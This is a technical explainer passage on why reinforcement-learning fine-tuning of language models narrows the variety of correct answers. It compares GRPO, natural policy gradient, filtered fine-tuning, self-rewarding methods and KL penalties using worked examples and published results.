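GRPO multiplies all the logit changes for a prompt by the same number, so both methods pass through the same policies. GRPO only moves through them faster, especially near the end. The rarer answer loses share from the first step, but its probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.17, at around m = 0.75, and then falls. At 90 per cent accuracy, the rarer answer is still more likely than it was at the start. Most of the loss comes later, when there is little accuracy left to gain.

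Lochab and colleagues derive the same expression for GRPO, multiplied by the number of rollouts, and conclude that the drift accelerates as the gap between the two answers widens. To reach that conclusion, they treat the advantage of a correct answer as fixed. In the example, GRPO's rate rises from 0.15 to 0.21 at m = 0.5 but has fallen to 0.09 by m = 0.99.

Small groups weaken the late drift further. With eight rollouts and m = 0.99, 92 per cent of groups are entirely correct and produce no update. The average drift is then about 25 per cent of what the formula gives, compared with about 70 per cent at m = 0.9.

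### The same reward without the drift

Changing the way the trainer measures a step can remove the drift. Plain gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move. Natural policy gradient, an older method, measures it by how far the policy's probability distribution moves. With one logit per answer, the natural gradient changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone:

correct answer: 1 − m

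incorrect answer: −m

Without the factor p_i, all correct answers gain the same amount, so their ratio does not change. The policy in the example would keep its original two-to-one split as m approaches 1. Estimating this gradient from samples requires dividing each sampled answer's update by that answer's probability, which makes the estimate noisy. The noise moves the ratio up and down but does not, on average, shift it towards the likelier answer.

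Both methods maximise the same expected reward, so the drift comes from following the ordinary gradient in the logits, not from the reward. Neither formula describes a real language model exactly, because a model has no separate logit for each answer. Most training runs also use Adam or a variant, which rescales the update to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

### What happens when the solutions start equal

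The formula gives no drift between two correct answers with the same probability, but this balance is unstable. Six correct rollouts divide evenly among three equally likely solutions only 12 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, at least one solution gets more than its share of the update. The policy is then more likely to draw that solution in the next group, and the average drift now favours it.

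Lochab and colleagues compare this with a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball adds another of the same colour. The comparison captures the role of chance, but the classical urn settles at a random mixture of colours, and the expected share of each colour never changes. The policy goes all the way to one solution because of the additional drift in its logits.

They tested the whole account on a simulated policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and one logit per output. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from each of three starting points, using five random seeds per starting point.

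| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output came to dominate | Final entropy, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The likeliest at the start, in all five runs | about 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The likeliest at the start, in all five runs | about 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | (not given) |

The entropies of the distribution among correct solutions correspond to about 1.2 and 1.4 effective solutions, out of a maximum of three. The total probability of correct solutions stayed high throughout, so a graph of accuracy would not have shown the change.

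When the outputs started equally likely, every run still collapsed, and which output came to dominate was arbitrary. The solution a trained model produces most often therefore need not be better than the others, or even have been more common before training. A mild initial skew, however, decided which output dominated in all five runs. Pretrained models rarely start with equal probabilities, so the initial ranking probably matters more in practice than chance.

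### Solutions that drop out of the sample

A solution with a probability of 0.05 is absent from 66 per cent of groups of eight rollouts. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so in the one-logit model the logit of an absent answer doesn't move. Its probability can still change, because the softmax divides by a total that includes all the other answers.

Suppose solution A has a probability of 0.45, solution B has 0.05, and the remaining 0.5 is spread thinly over many different wrong answers. A group contains four copies of A and four different wrong answers. With a step size of 1, the update averaged over the group raises A's logit by 0.5. Solution B is as correct as A, but its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.039.

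A solution with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about one of every 125 groups of eight rollouts. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a solution whose probability is well below one over the group size receives effectively no signal and cannot recover. This is too strong as a mathematical statement, because a rare solution that does appear gets the same push to its logit as any other correct rollout in the group, and the average drift already accounts for the groups in which it is absent. However, recovery may depend on the solution being sampled, which may never happen in a run of limited length.

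Real training runs are short in this sense. In their language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass, so the model attempted each problem 16 times. A solution with a constant probability of 0.05 would have a 44 per cent chance of never appearing in those attempts.

The same figures show a limit of the one-logit model. Two updates on a problem cannot reproduce feedback that took up to 300 steps in the simulation. If the same feedback narrows real models, it must work across problems. An update that favours one kind of solution on one problem changes the weights the model uses on all the others. The simulation has a single prompt and no shared weights, so it cannot show how strong this effect is.

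### Training with more rollouts

Sampling more rollouts per prompt leaves fewer correct solutions unsampled. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed how the number of rollouts affects the total probability of correct outputs, then trained a language model with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16.

Their theorem covers one small update to a single softmax over tokens. It splits the change in correct mass into three terms. The first comes from sampled correct tokens, which the update raises, and the second from sampled incorrect tokens, which it lowers. Neither of these can reduce the correct mass. The third comes from the tokens that nobody sampled, and is proportional to

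S × (m U_incorrect − (1 − m) U_correct)

S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each multiplied by the token's probability, and each U is the sum of the squared probabilities of the unsampled tokens of one kind, correct or incorrect. When S is positive, the update lowers every unsampled logit. This pushes the total probability of correct tokens down if the unsampled correct tokens include a few likely ones, and up if the unsampled incorrect tokens include a few likely ones. When S is negative, these effects reverse.

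A solution absent from the sampled group does not always lose probability. Unlike the update in the theorem, GRPO leaves an absent answer's logit unchanged, but the answer's probability still depends on what the group contained. If most of the group repeats one wrong answer, the penalties on that answer free probability for all the others, including correct ones that were not sampled. The same thing happened at the start of the earlier example, where the rarer answer gained probability at the expense of a dominant wrong one.

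With N rollouts, a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the unsampled sums on average. For p = 0.05, this is 0.0017 with eight rollouts and practically zero with 512, so a large group makes the third term negligible for all but very rare tokens. But the theorem concerns the total correct mass and does not limit how unevenly that mass is divided. More rollouts also do not remove the average drift between two correct answers, because its rate, (1 − m)(p₁ − p₂), does not depend on group size.

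Liu and colleagues tracked individual correct tokens in a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, and groups of 4 to 51,200 samples. With small groups, some correct tokens lost probability over the 1,000 steps. With the largest groups, every correct token gained probability. But all the correct tokens except one anchor token started with the same logit, so the simulation mostly tested how tokens are harmed when they aren't sampled, not how an early lead grows. The optimiser, AdamW, also divides each logit's update by the size of its recent updates, which in a one-logit model removes much of the advantage of likelier tokens.

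The language-model experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the average scores after further training on the same hardware.

| Rollouts per prompt | Further training | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 0 hours | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
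| 512 | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Larger groups of rollouts improved results on mathematics and code by about one point or less in comparable time. Part of the gain may come from generating more samples. Large groups generated samples twice as fast on the same machines, and that run had produced 14.1 million samples after 123 hours, compared with 10.4 million after 134 hours with small groups. Liu and colleagues tested only these two group sizes on the model, and they compared single-attempt success without counting distinct solutions. The experiment therefore supports using larger groups to increase accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they preserve variety.

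### Which correct answers gain in a real model

A direct test is to check which of a model's correct answers became more likely after training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) does this for formal theorem proving. The model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so an accepted proof is almost certainly valid.

In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that already had some skill at writing Lean proofs, for one pass over 9,600 theorems with 32 rollouts per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by probability under the starting model, then checked whether each correct proof was more probable after training. Correct proofs that ranked high at the start were more likely to gain probability, and the rarest ones almost never did. On held-out theorems, the trained model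 solved a clearly larger share than the starting model within up to 16 attempts, but a smaller share at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

The simplest version of the theory does not predict this result, although it looks like the predicted drift. Long proofs are rarely identical, so nearly every sampled text occurs once in its group. If each text had its own logit, training would raise the logit of every correct text in the group by the same amount, and rare texts would gain as readily as common ones. The result surprised He and colleagues because the GRPO objective counts relative increases in probability, and a rare proof needs very little extra probability to double. They attribute the bias towards common proofs to the optimiser.

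A more specific explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every proof, so rewarding one proof also raises the probability of others that resemble it. Proofs in a common style gain more from this than unusual ones, and updates for common styles may lower an unusual proof's probability. The final model had also trained on thousands of later theorems, so these side effects had time to outweigh the increase from the unusual proof's own reward. This explanation fits the measurement, but He and colleagues did not isolate the effect. Their ranking uses the probability of the whole text, which is generally lower for longer proofs, so length may account for part of the pattern.

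The theoretical papers handle this problem by treating a group of similar texts as one answer. Lochab and colleagues define each answer in their theorems as a cluster of solutions with the same reasoning strategy and give the cluster a single logit. This assumes that rewarding one text raises the probability of all the other texts in its cluster equally.

Without this assumption, the drift can favour the less common strategy. Suppose strategy A has a total probability of 0.4, divided equally among 100 wordings, and strategy B has 0.1, all on one wording. If each wording has its own logit, the update raises each of A's logits in proportion to 0.004 and B's single logit in proportion to 0.1, so B gains on A. The more common strategy pulls ahead only if rewarding one of its wordings also makes its other wordings more likely. Real models clearly generalise from one wording to another to some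 extent, but none of these papers measures how much, and the strength of the drift between strategies depends on it.

He and colleagues also found that taking more gradient steps on each batch reduced the bias. They argue that likely proofs reach GRPO's clipping limit first, so the later steps act mainly on unlikely ones. During the single pass through the training set, the frozen starting model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with two steps per batch solved 8,008. The two-step run also had a KL penalty five times as strong, so the extra step may not explain all of the improvement.

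### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that maximising expected reward leads inevitably to collapse, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their theorem, again for one logit per outcome and exact gradient ascent, gives the growth of the log-ratio as

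p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i. For two equally good outcomes this is a(p_i − p_j), which is the drift derived above. From this equation they argue that the outcome with the largest product p_i a_i pulls ahead, that its lead increases the product further, and that the ratio grows exponentially until the policy produces only that outcome.

The equation is correct, but the argument built on it has gaps. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the exact dynamics leave the policy unchanged. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outcomes grows only while the policy still gives some probability to a worse one. This growth is not exponential, because the advantage shrinks as the best outcomes gain probability. In the earlier example under plain policy gradient, elapsed time increases 8.5-fold between m = 0.99 and m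 = 0.999 while the ratio only triples, so the ratio grows roughly as the square root of time.

An early lead is also not always final when rewards differ. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. Multiplying each outcome's probability by the difference between its reward and the average reward gives about 0.12 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the first pulls ahead. The second still dominates eventually, contrary to what the argument above suggests. This follows from a proof by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, for the same kind of dynamics. In their model, a policy mixes several fixed component policies and training adjusts only the weights of the mixture. They prove that the weight of every component with less than the highest reward tends to zero.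 This can take a very long time, as the translation simulation by Choshen and colleagues showed.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several components tie for the highest reward and at least one other component earns less, the ratio of a likelier tied component's probability to a less likely one's strictly increases throughout training. This result is the strongest support for the claim that collapse is inevitable. The proof assumes that the components themselves never change and that training follows the exact gradient in the mixture's logits.

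That last assumption means the result depends on the optimisation algorithm. Natural policy gradient, for example, maximises the same expected reward but keeps the ratio fixed. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation still holds with an entropy bonus as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding a bonus changes the objective. If the bonus is for the entropy of whole answers, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded answers equal probability.

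In one of their experiments, a policy moves through a grid to either of two endpoints with the same reward. One endpoint can be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both endpoints early in GRPO training, but almost all its samples ended up at the one with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. If each path had its own independent logit and all the paths started out equally likely, the policy would not drift toward that endpoint on average, because all the logits would grow at the same rate. But paths on a grid share steps, so rewarding one path also makes neighbouring paths more likely. A solution that a language model can write in many ways may have a similar advantage.

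They also trained Gemma-3 4B with GRPO on puzzles that have several valid answers. Repeated sampling from the trained model recovered 16 per cent of the valid answers to puzzles about causal graphs, 32 per cent for three-dimensional structures and 10 per cent for Boolean expressions. Training with a modified reward, designed to cancel the factor p_i, gave much higher percentages. Standard GRPO therefore leaves many solutions unused, but without figures for the untrained model we cannot tell how many of them training removed.

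*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, attributes the collapse to how the advantage is calculated. In its example, a model completes a sentence with either "wedding", which has a reward of 1, or "party", which has a reward of 0.5, and the baseline is a running estimate of the reward. Each time the model outputs "party", the baseline drops, so the next "wedding" gets a positive advantage again. The same reward can therefore push up the logit of "wedding" without limit. The post proposes a separate baseline for each action, so that the advantage falls to zero once the model has learned the action's reward. The policy then settles at a probability of about 62 per cent for "wedding".

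Commenters replied that the oscillation comes from the way the example estimates the baseline, with a learning rate of 1, and does not cause collapse in general. The dynamics above support this: even with an exact baseline, "wedding" keeps a positive advantage as long as the policy sometimes chooses "party", so the probability of "wedding" approaches 1. This is the correct result for the stated objective because "wedding" earns more reward, so the example is not a case of choosing between equally good answers. One commenter added that when one option is clearly better, continuing to choose the worse one at a fixed rate means the total lost reward never stops growing.

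Tests of the proposal were inconclusive. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma played by a very small transformer, standard training found the best strategy, which alternates between cooperation and defection. The modified version kept a mixed strategy, but results varied between runs and the strategy seemed to drift towards random choice. Turner writes in a footnote that later evidence made him think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he first believed, although he stands by the analysis under its own assumptions.

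## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on its own rewarded samples?

In policy-gradient training, the trainer replaces the rollouts after one or a few parameter updates. A simpler procedure samples a large batch of answers, scores them, and trains the model on the good ones by ordinary maximum likelihood, often for many steps, before sampling again. The fitting step maximises

Σ w(y) log π(y | x), summed over the batch,

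where w(y) is a weight of zero or more computed from the reward. Because the batch stays fixed during the fit, the model has a definite target, and for an idealised model we can calculate where each round ends.

The procedure has several names, depending on the weights and the number of rounds. Reward-weighted regression uses the reward itself as the weight. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Peters and Schaal (2007). Rejection sampling is another name for filtered fine-tuning, and the filter can also be a threshold score. Meta used rejection sampling in 2023 to fine-tune its Llama 2 models. Expert iteration repeats the sampling, filtering and fitting over several rounds. STaR (2022), an early version for language models, trained the model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning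 led to a correct answer.

### The result of an exact fit

With the reward as the weight and unlimited samples, the quantity to maximise is Σ π_old(y) R(y) log π(y). Dividing it by the old policy's expected reward, J = Σ π_old(y) R(y), turns the coefficients of the logarithms into a probability distribution. A sum of this kind is largest when the model's distribution equals the coefficients, so

π_new(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / J

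Each round of fine-tuning multiplies each answer's probability by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Štrupl and colleagues prove this for positive rewards and a policy that can represent any distribution, and show that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next.

With rewards of 1 and 0, J equals m, the total probability of correct answers. An exact fit reduces the probability of every incorrect answer to 0 and divides that of each correct answer by m, so the ratios between correct answers stay the same. The policy in the previous section's example gave 0.2 and 0.1 to two correct answers and 0.7 to a wrong one. One exact fit changes these probabilities to 0.667, 0.333 and 0, and further rounds change nothing. Policy gradient had given the likelier correct answer 98 per cent of the total probability of correct answers by the time accuracy reached 99.9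 per cent.

Graded rewards have a different effect, because n rounds of fine-tuning multiply each answer's relative probability by its reward n times. The table shows this for two answers that start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.9 and 1.0.

| Rounds | Probability of the worse answer relative to the better | Share of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 63% |
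| 10 | 0.35 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The speed of concentration depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the trainer adds 1 to rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio between them rises from 0.9 to 0.95. After 20 rounds, the probability of the lower-reward output relative to the other is then multiplied by 0.36 instead of 0.12. Adding 1 to both rewards would not affect a policy gradient with a baseline.

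Right-or-wrong rewards can also have this compounding effect on solution methods. Suppose one method always gives a correct answer, and another does so 90 per cent of the time because the model sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out. If training shifts probability between the methods without reducing those mistakes, their expected rewards stay at 1.0 and 0.9, and the less reliable method declines as in the table, though here the narrowing reflects a real difference in quality.

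### Refitting to a finite sample

Real batches are finite, so suppose each round draws N correct answers to a prompt from a model that is just a table of probabilities. The fit then sets each answer's new probability to its share of those N. The distribution still narrows, even though no correct answer has an advantage over another.

After each round of refitting, the chance that two draws from the model differ is, on average, 1 − 1/N times what it was before, where N is the number of training samples. This is because each draw from the refitted model copies one of those samples. With probability 1/N, both draws copy the same sample and therefore agree. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which were independent draws from the previous model. After 10 rounds, about 26 per cent of the original chance remains with N = 8, and about 85 per cent with N = 64.

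This idealised model is the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before, and variants die out by chance even when none is fitter than the others. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that a simple model that learns only word frequencies and retrains on its own unfiltered text follows Wright–Fisher exactly. In the rewarded version, the variants are correct answers instead of words.

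Under random drift, a solution's expected share of the correct probability mass stays the same from round to round, so its chance of becoming the only survivor equals its initial share. A solution that starts with a third of the mass therefore has a one-in-three chance of taking over. If a single other solution held the remaining two thirds, repeatedly applying the average policy-gradient update would always eliminate the smaller one.

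But the tabular refit loses answers permanently, because it sets an absent answer's probability to zero and no later round can sample it. Under GRPO, a solution missing from one group can still appear in a later one. Keeping old data slows the loss. If each round replaces only half of the training data, Riis's variance formula gives a factor of 1 − 1/(4N) per round, so with N = 8, 73 per cent of the initial chance remains after 10 rounds.

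GRPO's finite groups produce the same kind of noise. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy fluctuates around its average path by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of rollouts per prompt, so quadrupling G halves the fluctuations. GRPO also pulls the policy towards more likely answers, which refitting to the sampled shares does not do.

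A neural network also generalises from its samples, so it doesn't copy them exactly. Two papers from 2026 measured the difference in models that learn from other models' output without a reward. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a small pretrained language model, OPT-125m, lost more rare words than drift predicts at the first copy and fewer afterwards. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* describes trained networks as following drift plus a measurable bias. The formula is therefore a useful baseline, but the figure of 26 per cent is not a forecast for a language model.

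### What happens to diversity over several rounds

Experiments with rewarded samples give mixed results on diversity. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tracked two measures of how many solutions were unique during expert iteration on grade-school arithmetic problems. Both measures rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy improved most, then levelled off or fell slightly. A table of probabilities refitted to its own samples could never gain a new solution, so the early rise must come from generalisation or from learning across problems. The larger, 13-billion-parameter model seemed to write a different text every time after four rounds, although much of the variation left the underlying calculation unchanged.

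Other studies found that diversity declined. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), the diversity of a single model's responses to competition problems dropped significantly over rounds of training on its own output. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models rate their own answers and trained them on the highly rated ones. Effective diversity fell as training went on, and within a handful of rounds, filtering by the models' ratings no longer gave better answers than not filtering.

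Fine-tuning a model on its own rewarded samples doesn't always reduce its ability to solve problems when it has many attempts. *OptProver* (2026) trained a theorem prover by expert iteration, and its success rates with one attempt (pass@1) and with 32 attempts (pass@32) both rose sharply in the first round and more slowly afterwards. These rates don't measure whether the prover had more or fewer ways to prove each theorem.

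Diversity may also depend on which model each round of fine-tuning starts from. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), each round of expert iteration sampled from the latest model but fine-tuned the original base model. The outputs shifted towards one dominant format more slowly than under online reinforcement learning, and the paper suggests that returning to the base model helped to preserve variety. But the models also learned less. One with 150 million parameters scored 60 per cent on the arithmetic test set after online reinforcement learning and less than 45 per cent after three rounds of expert iteration. Some of the preserved variety may therefore be due to weaker training.

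### Refreshing the rollouts less often

Policy gradient and exact refitting are the two ends of a range. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study an algorithm that takes S gradient steps on samples from a frozen copy of the policy, then refreshes the copy. With one logit per answer and unlimited samples, each step changes the logits in proportion to

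f_i R_i − J p_i

where f_i is the answer's probability in the frozen copy, p_i its current probability, and J the frozen copy's expected reward. Immediately after a refresh, f_i equals p_i and the expression is p_i(R_i − J), the ordinary policy gradient. As the fit continues, the change shrinks, and it reaches zero when p_i = f_i R_i / J, which is the exact fit derived above.

The policy provably converges to the best answer for any fixed number S of gradient steps per refresh, provided that the learning rate η is not too large. Let d be the difference between the best reward and the policy's expected reward. In the first phase, while ηSd is well above 1, the model nearly finishes fitting each set of samples before the next refresh, so extra steps on the same samples achieve little. Each refresh reduces d by at least a constant fraction, and the number of refreshes in this phase grows with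 the logarithm of ηS. After that, d falls in inverse proportion to the total number of gradient steps, whatever the value of S.

Infrequent refreshing makes the largest difference when the policy starts with a very low probability x on the best answer. Policy gradient then tends to settle on the second-best answer first, because the update to the best answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability. With K possible answers, policy gradient needs at least on the order of x^−(K−1) steps to escape. Refreshing every S steps, with S of order 1/x, reduces this to at most on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps. For three answers and x = 0.01, that is about 460 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, refreshing at every step left the policy at the second-best answer for a long time, while refreshing every 512 steps brought it close to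 the best answer.

The theorems assume strictly positive rewards and one best answer, so they don't cover ties. But the update formula can be applied to the earlier policy with two correct answers, assuming the trainer never refreshes the samples. The more likely answer's share of the probability on correct answers rises from 67 to about 72 per cent, when accuracy is 75 per cent, and then falls back towards 67. At 90 per cent accuracy its share is about 70 per cent, compared with 83 per cent under policy gradient. Training is slower, however, and takes about 26 units of time to reach 90 per cent accuracy instead of 10.

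Training for a long time on one finite batch of samples makes the model reproduce the batch's chance variations almost completely, whereas a single small step reproduces only a little of them. Drawing new samples less often therefore weakens the systematic shift towards the likelier answer but causes more random drift per batch, so it works best with many samples per prompt.

### When the model supplies its own reward

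So far, the reward has come from outside the model. Some methods instead train on unlabelled problems and reward the answers that the model itself scores highest, so the aim of training is to narrow the output distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this as "sharpening", with the base model's log-probability of an answer as the reward. One of their algorithms samples N answers per prompt, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept.

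Fine-tuning a model on its own rewarded samples can raise accuracy because the model's likeliest complete answer is often better than the one it would normally write. That answer is hard to find because choosing the likeliest token at each position may not produce the likeliest whole sequence. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that picking the likeliest of 50 samples often beat choosing the likeliest token at each step. The method depends on the base model already producing the likeliest answer reasonably often. The number of samples needed grows with the average of one over that answer's probability.

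In a second algorithm, even the exact optimum does not preserve the ratios between correct answers. The algorithm penalizes the policy for departing from the base model, with strength β, and the optimal policy is proportional to the base probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.5 the power is 3, so a two-to-one ratio becomes eight to one. At β = 0.1 the power is 11, and the same ratio becomes 2,048 to one. Repeated fitting has a similar effect when the reward is the chance that another sample gives the same answer. This reward equals the answer's own probability, so each exact fit squares the ratio, and two to one becomes 256 to one after three rounds.

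Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples a group of answers and rewards those that match the most common one. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average update for groups of three. When there are only two possible answers and the first has probability p, the update towards the first is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1) under plain REINFORCE. Compared with plain REINFORCE, the update is 2/3 as large if the group mean is subtracted and √2 times as large with GRPO's full normalisation. All three versions shift probability towards whichever answer already has more than half of it, whether or not that answer is correct.

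Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong a counteracting term must be to prevent collapse. In one model, the reward is agreement with another sample, and an added term of strength c pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. Below c = 1/n, the policy almost always converges on the answer that was most common at the start. Above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends with all answers equally likely, which prevents collapse but also erases everything the model had learned about the question. For ten answers, these boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer leads and the others are equal, preventing collapse requires c above 0.18 when the leader starts at 20 per cent, and above 0.275 when it starts at 45 per cent. Collapse is therefore easier to prevent early in training,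 when the leader's probability is lower.

One analysis of TTRL covers a bonus for rare answers, equal to c times −log of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a group of G answers that still produces an update typically has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer earns a reward of 1 for being the majority, while the other answer's bonus is larger by c log(G − 1). The bonus therefore resists collapse only if c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of eight. If the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, this threshold rises to 1.55 because the division enlarges the majority's lead.

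They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed onto a single one for 66 to 79 per cent of the tracked problems after 200 steps. When they added a bonus with c = 0.6 before the division, this share fell to at most 2 per cent in all six runs. When they added the same bonus after the division, it was 62 to 77 per cent.

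| | pass@1 | pass@32 | Accuracy when a second model picks from 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | (not given) | 0.603 |
| TTRL | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| TTRL with the bonus | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

The bonus preserved correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. For a user with a good way to choose among 32 answers, the untrained model was still the best of the three. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question in their model, a term that treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities. Such a term can keep a correct minority answer available, but moving that answer ahead of a wrong majority requires outside information, such as a program that checks answers.

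## Does a penalty for leaving the original model preserve diversity?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model seems like a natural way to protect diversity, because the reference model still has every solution that training might remove. GRPO includes such a KL penalty as an option. How well it works depends on which policy best balances reward against the penalty, and on whether a training run of normal length reaches that policy.

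### The best policy under a penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength β, the trainer maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), both parts fit into one sum:

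J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a probability distribution,

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

and J(π) becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G). The policy appears only in the second term, which is zero when π equals G and negative otherwise, so G is the unique optimum. The result is well known, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this short proof. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

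G(y₁)/G(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

### Equal rewards keep the old ratios

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. The earlier example had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on two correct answers and 0.7 on a wrong one. With that policy as the reference model, and rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is as follows.

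| β | Likelier correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.462 |
| 0.25 | 0.639 | 0.320 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.6666 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 |

A smaller β raises accuracy without changing the two-to-one split between the correct answers. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which is also the result of one exact round of filtered fine-tuning. When β is exactly zero, every split between the correct answers is equally optimal, and ordinary policy gradient increases the likelier answer's share.

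GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this conclusion. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √m instead of the correct mass m. Both quantities depend only on m, but the KL divergence has a separate term for the within-correct distribution q. This term, m KL(q ‖ q_ref), is smallest when q equals the reference model's within-correct distribution, q_ref.

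The penalty therefore preserves whatever diversity the reference model had and adds none. If a method accounts for 0.1 per cent of the probability that the reference model gives to correct answers, it keeps that share at the optimum for every β, and a sample of 256 correct answers will omit it 77 per cent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe such optima as collapsed by design, but with equal rewards that description fits only when the reference model already heavily favoured some correct answers over others.

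### Unequal rewards

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other at a penalty weight of β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01, and about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely at β = 0.001, a common setting. Repeated fine-tuning on reward-weighted samples would need about 950 rounds to produce that last ratio between answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

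When the higher-reward answer is rarer under the reference model, the penalty weight β determines whether the trained model favours it or the more common answer. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. In theory, the two groups are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

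The same magnification applies to the two methods discussed earlier, one always correct and the other correct 90 per cent of the time. If training can only shift probability between them, the less reliable method practically disappears at β = 0.001. If training could instead lower the probability of each faulty text separately, the balance between the methods would stay close to the original.

### How hard a small penalty pulls

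The optimal policy may preserve a two-to-one split between correct answers, but at small β, losing the split barely lowers the objective. A policy that always gives the likelier correct answer has a KL divergence from the reference model of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, compared with 1.20 for the policy that keeps the split. At β = 0.001, this difference lowers the objective by 0.0004, so an extra 0.04 percentage points of accuracy would offset a complete collapse to one answer.

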